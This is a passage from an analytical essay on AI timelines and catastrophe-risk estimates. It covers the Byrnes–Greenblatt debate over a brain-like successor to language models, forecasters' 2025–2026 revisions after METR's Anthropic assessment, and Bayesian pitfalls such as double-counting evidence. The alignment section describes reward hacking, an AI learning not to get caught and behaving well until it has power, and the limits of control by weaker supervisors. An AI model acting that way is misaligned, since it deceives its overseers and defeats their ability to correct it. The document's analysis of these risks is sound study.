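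Greenblatt thinks the first dangerous version would need a large data centre. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a big cluster would train an AI that could automate much of AI research. He expects takeoff to last from about six months to a few years, whichever paradigm leads to it, and gives some probability to about a decade.

Byrnes doubts that mixing in a language model would help. A person who automatically repeated what others said in a given situation would probably learn less from them, because the person would never stop to ask what the words meant. He expects an AI trained partly to imitate text to be no better than a language model until developers remove the imitation. Another objection is that evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which had to be useful, so partial copies of the brain should be useful too.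 But someone copying a finished steam engine piece by piece may find that it doesn't run until the last piece is added.

The progress of 2026 strengthens both positions. A half-finished successor to language models now has to compete with AI that proves famous theorems, so it could go unnoticed for longer. But companies also have much better language models to combine it with. If the missing ability can be added to a language model, as better long-term learning might be, even its first crude form should be valuable, and takeoff would probably be closer to Greenblatt's description. If the ability works only as part of a completely different system, Byrnes is more likely to be right.

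### Why a brain-like AI might be harder to align

Byrnes thinks language models behave fairly well because they get most of their abilities by imitating people. He illustrates this with invented numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. Before any training, a network might have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing it correctly. After learning to predict human text, the chance might be 0.1%, and after reinforcement learning, 30%. In this example, imitation improves the chance by a factor of 10⁴⁷ and reinforcement learning by a factor of only 300. Through imitation, models also learn human habits such as helping and keeping promises, which later training only has to favour.

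A brain-like AI would observe people without automatically copying them. Byrnes gives the example of a man queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts can learn from him how to get ice cream, but won't want to queue or respect the queue unless that helps them get something they already want. Such an AI would learn a great deal about what people value without coming to value it, and would treat people like any other complicated part of its surroundings.

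Its goals would come from its reward function, the code that scores its behaviour. Reinforcement learning often finds ways to earn a high score that the programmers never intended. One program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. Byrnes says nobody knows what reward function would make a powerful AI of this kind safe. If the code punishes bad behaviour that people notice, the AI may learn not to get caught. It could then behave well until it had the power to do as it liked.

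Testing such an AI before release would offer less protection, because it would keep learning afterwards and might think of plans and ways of seeing the world that it didn't have during testing. Supervision by a weaker, trusted AI would have a similar problem. If the stronger AI had spent six months building a company, the supervisor couldn't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what it had learned in that time.

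These arguments also apply to future language models. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers rewards any method that passes the check, and companies now use much more of it. Byrnes expects that if language models did reach AGI, they would do so by relying less on imitation, the main reason today's models seem safe. A forecaster who agrees with him should also give a high conditional risk to superintelligence from language models, so proof of a limit would change their estimate less.

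Byrnes sees some reason for hope. Programmers will write an AI's reward function themselves, whereas evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly. Most people care about others and want to follow norms, so a reward function with that effect must be possible. He suspects that the human version amounts to a few dozen or a few hundred lines of code, and he is trying to work out what they are.

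### How much safety research would carry over

*How hard a problem is alignment* attributes the fall in its author's P(doom) over the last half-decade primarily to the properties of language models and progress in aligning them, though the author guesses that alignment research is only 10–20% complete. If a successor to language models lacked those properties, part of the reason for the lower estimate would disappear.

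Greenblatt accepts that different kinds of AI can pose very different alignment problems, but he expects many of today's methods to transfer, including training on human feedback, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), and control (preventing an AI from doing harm even if it tries to). The next table shows what these and some other safety measures would need from the new AI.

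| Safety measure | What it needs from the new AI |
|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Good behaviour that feedback can reinforce without being fooled |
| Reading the AI's written reasoning | Reasoning in a language people understand |
| Interpretability | Internal workings that don't change too much after researchers study them |
| Control by a weaker, trusted AI | A weaker AI that people can trust and that can follow the stronger one's work |
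| Rules for large training runs | Training that needs a large data centre |

The disagreement is clearest over training on human feedback. Developers use it lightly on language models, to choose among behaviours the model has already learned. If they train too heavily on it, the model produces meaningless outputs that score well, such as one word repeated over and over. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would need much stronger reinforcement learning to become capable. It would then look for ways to fool the feedback with far more skill, and the results might be harmful.

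Greenblatt's case is stronger if the new AI contains a language model. It might then keep some human habits and reason partly in words, and supervisors could compare it with older models they understand. But if Byrnes is right that a single gaming card is enough for such an AI, rules for data centres would do little, and teams with less safety experience might build it.

Safety work is most likely to stay useful after a change of paradigm if it doesn't depend on how the AI learns. Better computer security, staff who know how to investigate strange behaviour, and agreements about when to stop a project would help with almost any powerful AI. Researchers could also use a long wait to study how to align the next kind of AI, but only if they knew roughly what it would look like.

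### Forecaster A after proof of a limit

Suppose Forecaster A learns that language models have a fundamental limit and revises the arrival dates as follows. The last column uses A's old conditional risks of 50%, 35% and 20%.

| Arrival | Old probability | New probability | New contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 30% | 2% | 1% |
| 2030–2039 | 35% | 18% | 6.3% |
| 2040–2099 | 25% | 55% | 11% |
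| Not this century | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Overall risk by 2100 falls from 32.25% to 18.3%. But A chose the old conditional risks partly because later arrival allows more time for safety research. If a new paradigm makes much of that research useless, a conditional risk of 20% may be far too low for the decades after 2040. The next table shows what happens if A raises the conditional risk for every arrival from 2030 on.

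| Conditional risk from 2030 on | Overall risk by 2040 | Overall risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (35%, then 20%) | 7.3% | 18.3% |
| 40% | 8.2% | 30.2% |
| 55% | 10.9% | 41.2% |

The break-even point for 2100 is about 43%. Arrivals before 2030 still contribute one point, so the remaining 73% of arrival probability must contribute 31.25 points to restore the old total, and 31.25 divided by 73 is 42.8%. Later dates alone therefore don't determine whether A's estimate for the century should rise or fall.

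A's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2040 falls whatever the successor is like. A now gives superintelligence only a 20% chance of arriving by then, so even if every arrival in the 2030s ended in catastrophe, the risk would be 19%, well below the original 27.25%. Proof of a limit would therefore be good news for the next decade or so.

A can reach the break-even point for 2100 without being convinced by Byrnes. With the old conditional risks, the average risk for arrivals from 2030 on is 23.7%. Suppose A thinks the risk would be 80% with a successor of the kind Byrnes describes and 23.7% with any other. If A gives Byrnes's version a probability of about one in three, the average rises to 43%, and the later dates no longer lower the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

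A's new dates also assume a much longer wait than Alexander's. His formula, counted from the end of 2026, gives a successor to the transformer a 25% chance of appearing before 2030, 34% in the 2030s, 30% later in the century and 11% after that. These figures are close to A's forecast before the proof. If superintelligence followed immediately, the old conditional risks would give an overall risk of 30.4%, less than two points below A's original estimate. If superintelligence took three years to follow, it would be 25.6%.

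If A expects proof of a fundamental limit to change the risk, A should expect proof that there is no limit to change it in the opposite direction, because the two results, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to the present estimate. Suppose A gives a limit a 20% chance and puts the overall risk at 32.25%. If proof of a limit would lower the risk to 18.3%, proof that there was none should raise it to 35.7%. If proof of a limit would instead raise the risk to 41.2%, proof that there was none should lower it to 30%. So anyone who fears the successor to language models enough to hold the second view should lower their estimate for the century a little when language models keep improving, even though superintelligence would then probably arrive sooner.

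## How forecasters revised their estimates in 2025 and 2026

Many forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI later during 2025, and many of the same people moved them earlier again during 2026. Their published revisions show how much of each change came from evidence about AI and, in a few cases, whether their estimates of catastrophe risk changed with the date.

### The later dates of 2025

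At the start of 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031, six and a half years away. By January 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, they expected it in November 2033, almost eight years away.

Part of that 28-month shift can be explained without any evidence that progress has slowed. If the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, assuming it hasn't arrived already, stays constant, then a year without AGI moves the median one year later. That would account for 12 of the 28 months and leave 16 to explain. If the chance rises over time, the median would move by less than a year, leaving more than 16 months to explain.

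The technical reasons for the remaining months were mostly disappointments about reasoning models. A senior employee at an AI company told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he had seen one plausible path to unexpectedly rapid progress, which was that training on mathematics and code would make models good at everything else. By late 2025 he considered that path more or less ruled out, which is a sound reason to lower the probability of the earliest dates.

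AI progress had accelerated by most of Epoch AI's measures, and on its general index the best models had improved twice as fast since April 2024 as before. GPT-5, which much of the press treated as a failure, was on the faster trend. Progress in 2025 was slow only compared with the surge that people had hoped for after OpenAI's first reasoning models. Forecasters had good reason to move AGI later if they had expected that surge, but very little if they had expected the trend to continue.

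### What *AI 2027* had predicted

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported this as a delay to a "doom timeline", with autonomous coding moving from 2027 into the 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario and that his own forecast was now "around 2030". He added that the group's forecasts had already been later than 2027 when it published the scenario.

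AI 2027 described the course of events its authors thought most likely, and the most likely date in such a forecast is earlier than the median. According to 80,000 Hours, the authors expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than the scenario shows. So a reader who subtracts 2027 from a later forecast will count that year and a half as a delay, even though it was already part of the authors' original estimate.

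The December revision also corrected a mistake in the group's first model, which had left out most of the effect of ideas becoming harder to find as AI improves. The correction moved the forecast one or two years later. It would have been needed even if AI had advanced exactly as the scenario described, so only the change that remains after both adjustments is evidence that progress was slow in 2025.

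### The return to earlier dates

The mood reversed within weeks. On the same day in early February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and both companies said their models had helped to build themselves. 80,000 Hours had recorded its explanation of the pessimism on 29 January and had to add an update.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts for an "automated coder" quantify the reversal. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

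| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, the AI Futures Project gave several reasons for the change. Three newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. These cuts were based partly on new evidence about AI and partly on METR's new set of tasks. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required for an automated coder, which would by itself account for about six of the roughly 18 months by which his date moved.

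The August change was small, and Lifland and colleagues said they mainly felt more confident. They still disagreed a great deal. The middle 80% of Kokotajlo's forecast ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. They work in the same small group and use the same model, so most of the difference must come from how they judge the same evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

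The main cause of the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

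METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the growth of that score at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

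Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the tests put the acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would mean that the acceleration is smaller than it looks.

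METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

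If progress speeds up to 1.9 times its old rate and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues used this figure, to which their most aggressive model had assigned a probability of less than 4% in August. They estimated that it put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had seemed too fast a few months earlier.

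Such a surprising result should change a forecast a lot, but the uncertainty in the measurement limits how much. Suppose a forecaster gave an acceleration this large a 4% chance, and thinks METR would publish a result like this 60% of the time if the acceleration were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After the report, the probability is 2.4 / (2.4 + 9.6), or 20%. Filtering the model to keep only the simulations that match the estimate in effect raises it to 100%. A forecaster who had doubted the model in August and started from 20% would now be at 60%. How much the report should have changed a forecast therefore depends a good deal on how much the forecaster had trusted the model, which turned out to need repair.

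### From a faster pace to a date

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, because progress comes from computing power as well as better software. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate and finds that if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double.

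Better software requires both researchers and chips for experiments. On the simple assumption that these matter equally and the supply of chips stays fixed, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Ideas also run out faster at the higher pace, so researchers must keep getting faster to maintain it. Cotra estimates roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimate theirs at about twelvefold.

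Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the removed evidence. Her estimate depends heavily on squaring the threefold improvement in software. If labour mattered twice as much as chips, the exponent would be 1.5 instead of 2, and the same improvement would need a speed-up of about five. Still, her argument explains why forecasters reacted so strongly to a figure that sounds modest. If AI already speeds up researchers tenfold and keeps improving, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

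Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's judgment about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
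| Extrapolate how much each further point on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Filter the AI Futures Model for a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |

In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given a 50% chance of such an AI before 2029. In November, everyone in the group thought it likely to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

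Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier, though not as far. Patel, who had argued in 2025 that the inability to learn on the job would hold language models back, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. Christiano thinks that an AI takeover within six to 12 months is possible. Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

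Sceptics can argue that the public evidence for a faster pace is thin, because on Anthropic's released models alone, progress could look like a single jump with Claude Mythos and the same rate before and after it. Mowshowitz acknowledges that this was a reasonable reading until the scores of unreleased models became available. Some well-known sceptics have also shortened their estimates, though over a longer period. Marcus dismissed *AI 2027* as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", but 80,000 Hours reports that he and LeCun once thought AI that could replace a human worker was decades away and now think it is about ten years away.

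### Who had been too slow

Just before the METR report, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd found that events the leaders predicted within six months usually took six to 18.

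| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, on the FrontierMath test | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters, on the time horizon at 80% success | Three hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters, on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
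| AI researchers, on solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026, and the certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November |

Todd includes his own mistakes. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem in mathematics by December 2027. He also misread test scores near the bottom of the scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who expect scores to rise by the same number of points every year will therefore predict gains that are too slow until scores approach the maximum.

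His other explanation is that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or progress would return to its older, slower rate, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between. This was reasonable given the uncertainty, but it was bound to be wrong whichever trend continued. It also means that many of the misses in the table share a cause, so five of them are weaker evidence of a general bias than they appear.

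Forecasters did not underestimate AI in every area. Most expected it to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Forecasters most clearly underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Someone correcting for past errors should bring forward dates that depend on such tasks, but has less reason to bring forward dates that depend on judgment.

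Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts because events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. It underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. In 2025, many people had cited the scenario as the typical example of exaggerated expectations.

### Whether risk estimates moved with the dates

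Superforecasters' estimates changed roughly as the method in the earlier sections implies for people who come to expect AI sooner. In 2022, they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. In a survey from May and June 2026, they put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity at 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100 (Robins 2026, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*). The estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, even though half of the time had already passed, while the estimate for 2100 hardly changed.

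This happens when probability moves from later decades to earlier ones and the conditional risks stay low. The participants were different, though, and people find it hard to tell 0.01% from 0.1%, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

Robins, a writer, published his full calculation before and after his estimate changed. In June 2025, in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025), he estimated the probabilities of several developments that would each prevent catastrophe, such as AGI not arriving by 2040 or people managing to align superintelligence. Together these implied a 30.63% risk. He then reduced this to 2.76% by multiplying it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments seemed unworried too.

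By August 2026, after a year of rapid AI progress, his estimate was 17.42%, about six times the earlier figure. He had also changed how he combined his own view with other people's, so the increase doesn't show how much more dangerous he thought AI had become. He dropped two of the three adjustments and replaced the third with a weighted average, 60% for the superforecasters' 0.88% and 40% for his own 42.22%.

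His second article gives the 2025 figures as 37.5% and 3.38%, probably because he had since revised one of the claims. Applying each method to each year's numbers separates the effect of the method from the effect of the numbers.

| | 2025 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| His own view in 2025: 37.5% | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| His own view in 2026: 42.22% | 3.8% | 17.4% |

Changing the method adds 12 to 14 percentage points to the estimate, and changing Robins's view of AI adds less than two. Most of the smaller increase comes from expecting AGI sooner. Robins lowered the chance that AGI won't arrive by 2040 from 15% to 5%, and since every route to catastrophe in his calculation needs AGI by then, this multiplies the risk by 95/85. That alone would raise his own estimate from 37.5% to 41.9%. His other changes roughly cancelled out. He became more hopeful that people would notice and stop a misaligned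 AI, and less hopeful that intelligence would make it good.

The first method had a mathematical flaw. Robins called his three adjustments Bayes factors, but he multiplied the probability by them instead of the odds. As a reader noticed at the time, this meant the result could never be above 9%, even if he had started at 100%. Applied to the odds, the same factors would have lowered 37.5% to 5.1%.

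The second method is better, but Robins acknowledges that it is still fragile. He chose the 60% weight by judgment and mentions that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the log odds with the same weights would give 4.9% instead of 17.4%. For anyone who gives other people's opinions this much weight, the averaging method affects the estimate far more than whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2035.

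Other risk estimates could also change less than the shift in dates suggests. Under the conditional risks that Lifland published in 2022, becoming certain that AGI would arrive before 2030 would raise the overall risk from his original 50% to about 60%. The November forecasts sharply change estimates of how much time is left to prepare, but they change P(doom) much less for someone who already thought AI was about as dangerous whenever it arrived.

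### When a change of mind should come sooner

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2023 that many people were becoming worried about AI too late. They raised their estimates of the risk when they saw an impressive new model, although they had expected impressive models all along. If they could foresee that the next model would worry them more, they should have been more worried already.

In his example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should therefore be 80% × 50% plus 20% × 10%, or 42%. If they say 10% because the danger feels remote, they are leaving out a reaction they expect to have and to endorse.

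The averaging rule also limits how often large changes should happen. Forecasters should give at most a 50% chance to their estimate ever doubling, and at most a 10% chance to its ever growing tenfold. Robins's estimate grew about fivefold in a year on his corrected figures, so in 2025 he should have given it at most a 19% chance of ever reaching 17.42%.

Carlsmith applied the argument to his own estimate. In 2021 he had put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, with a 65% chance that the dangerous kind of AI would exist by then. Together these implied a risk of less than 8% if such AI were built by then. When he imagined facing machines that outperformed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

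The rule allows changes in a predictable direction. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of leading to a waterfall. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will see a sign saying so a mile downstream. They will probably see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. They can expect this in advance without being mistaken, because there is also a one in five chance that they will see the sign and lower their estimate to zero. Similarly, people who expect AGI but think it fairly safe should expect to grow somewhat more worried as it approaches, and then relieved if it goes well.

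People also shouldn't trust every reaction they expect to have. Someone with a fear of flying knows they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on board, and shouldn't adopt that estimate now. Nor should anyone keep a bad estimate just to look consistent with their earlier self. Carlsmith thinks it is better to admit the mistake. Robins did something close to this, since most of his change corrected an error of method that more evidence about AI could not have fixed.

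Reversing direction once is not a sign of bad reasoning. A person whose estimate is 20% can give at most a two in three chance to its rising to 30%, and from there at most a seven in eight chance to its falling back. The chance of one such round trip can therefore be as high as 58%, but the chance of ten in a row can't be more than about half a per cent. Forecasters pushed their timelines back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026, which is roughly one round trip. If they repeat it every year, they are probably responding to the general mood more than to evidence.

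### Which changes the evidence justified

Kokotajlo's November revision can pass this test despite its size. Suppose that in August he saw a 4% chance of learning about a 1.7-fold acceleration, and that this news would have raised his estimate of the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 to 95%. That possibility contributes 3.8 percentage points to his August estimate of 50%, so his estimates under the other possibilities only need to average about 48%. A forecaster who sees very unlikely evidence should make a large revision, but that doesn't mean the earlier estimate was a mistake.

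Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the evidence should not have seemed so unlikely, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup with its model Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year. METR now thinks that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

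Forecasters had some reason to discount what the companies said, because employees often overestimate how much AI helps them and companies gain from appearing to be ahead. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up from Claude Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true speed-up of that size very unlikely, but said that it would justify radically shorter timelines if it proved real. Stating this in advance is good practice, but the forecast should already reflect the chance that the claim is true. If that chance is 10%, the forecast should already include a tenth of the radical change. Mowshowitz's complaint is fair about any forecasters who gave the companies' claims no weight until METR repeated them, but less fair about those who gave them a little weight and then changed their minds when an outside group had seen the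 data.

The swing towards calm in 2025 had less evidence behind it. Reasoning had not carried over to messy tasks and the hoped-for surge had not come, and both were real evidence. But 80,000 Hours thought in February 2026 that the swing had probably gone too far, and the measurements support this, since AI had kept to its faster trend throughout. It thought the renewed excitement was probably excessive too, but later evidence supports the excitement, because forecasters moved their dates even earlier in April, August and November.

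### One slow year, counted several times

Forecasters may have overshot in 2025 partly because they counted the same evidence more than once. People gave several reasons for pessimism that autumn: models were impressive in demonstrations but changed little at work, training on mathematics had not made them able to book flights, and they did not learn on the job as a new employee would. These problems are partly separate, but each helps explain why AI was less useful than people would expect from its test scores, so a forecaster who lowered the chance of early arrival once for each reason used that observation three times.

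For Forecaster A, a slow year, with a likelihood ratio of 30 to 80, lowers the chance of arrival before 2030 from 30% to 13.8%. The table compares this with applying the same ratio three times and then adds a single fast year with a ratio of 70 to 20.

| | Arrival before 2030 | Overall risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the slow year | 30% | 32.25% |
| Slow year counted once | 13.8% | 28.2% |
| Slow year counted three times | 2.2% | 25.2% |
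| Counted once, then a fast year | 36% | 33.8% |
| Counted three times, then a fast year | 7.3% | 26.5% |

A forecaster who counts the slow year three times almost rules out early arrival, as if 2030 had already passed without superintelligence. Even after the fast year, this forecaster gives early arrival only a 7% chance and will be astonished by the next piece of good evidence for it. A forecaster who counted correctly is by then slightly more worried than at the start.

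Forecasters can also count the same evidence more than once by deferring to each other. A forecaster might lower the chance of early arrival after seeing the data, lower it again because the AI Futures Project has moved its dates later, and again because Metaculus forecasters have, although all of them were looking at the same models. Kokotajlo says he partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt on how fast AI's help to programmers is growing, so even the experts' opinions are not fully independent.

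In November 2026 the risk was instead that forecasters would raise their estimates too far by counting the same evidence more than once. The AI Futures Project and Christiano were both reacting to METR's report, and several of the project's methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a list of separate forecasts suggests. If A treats the report as one fast year, the chance of arrival before 2030 rises from 30% to 60%. If A then counts the project's new forecast and Christiano's as two more fast years, it rises to 95%, even though the evidence comes from one investigation at one company.
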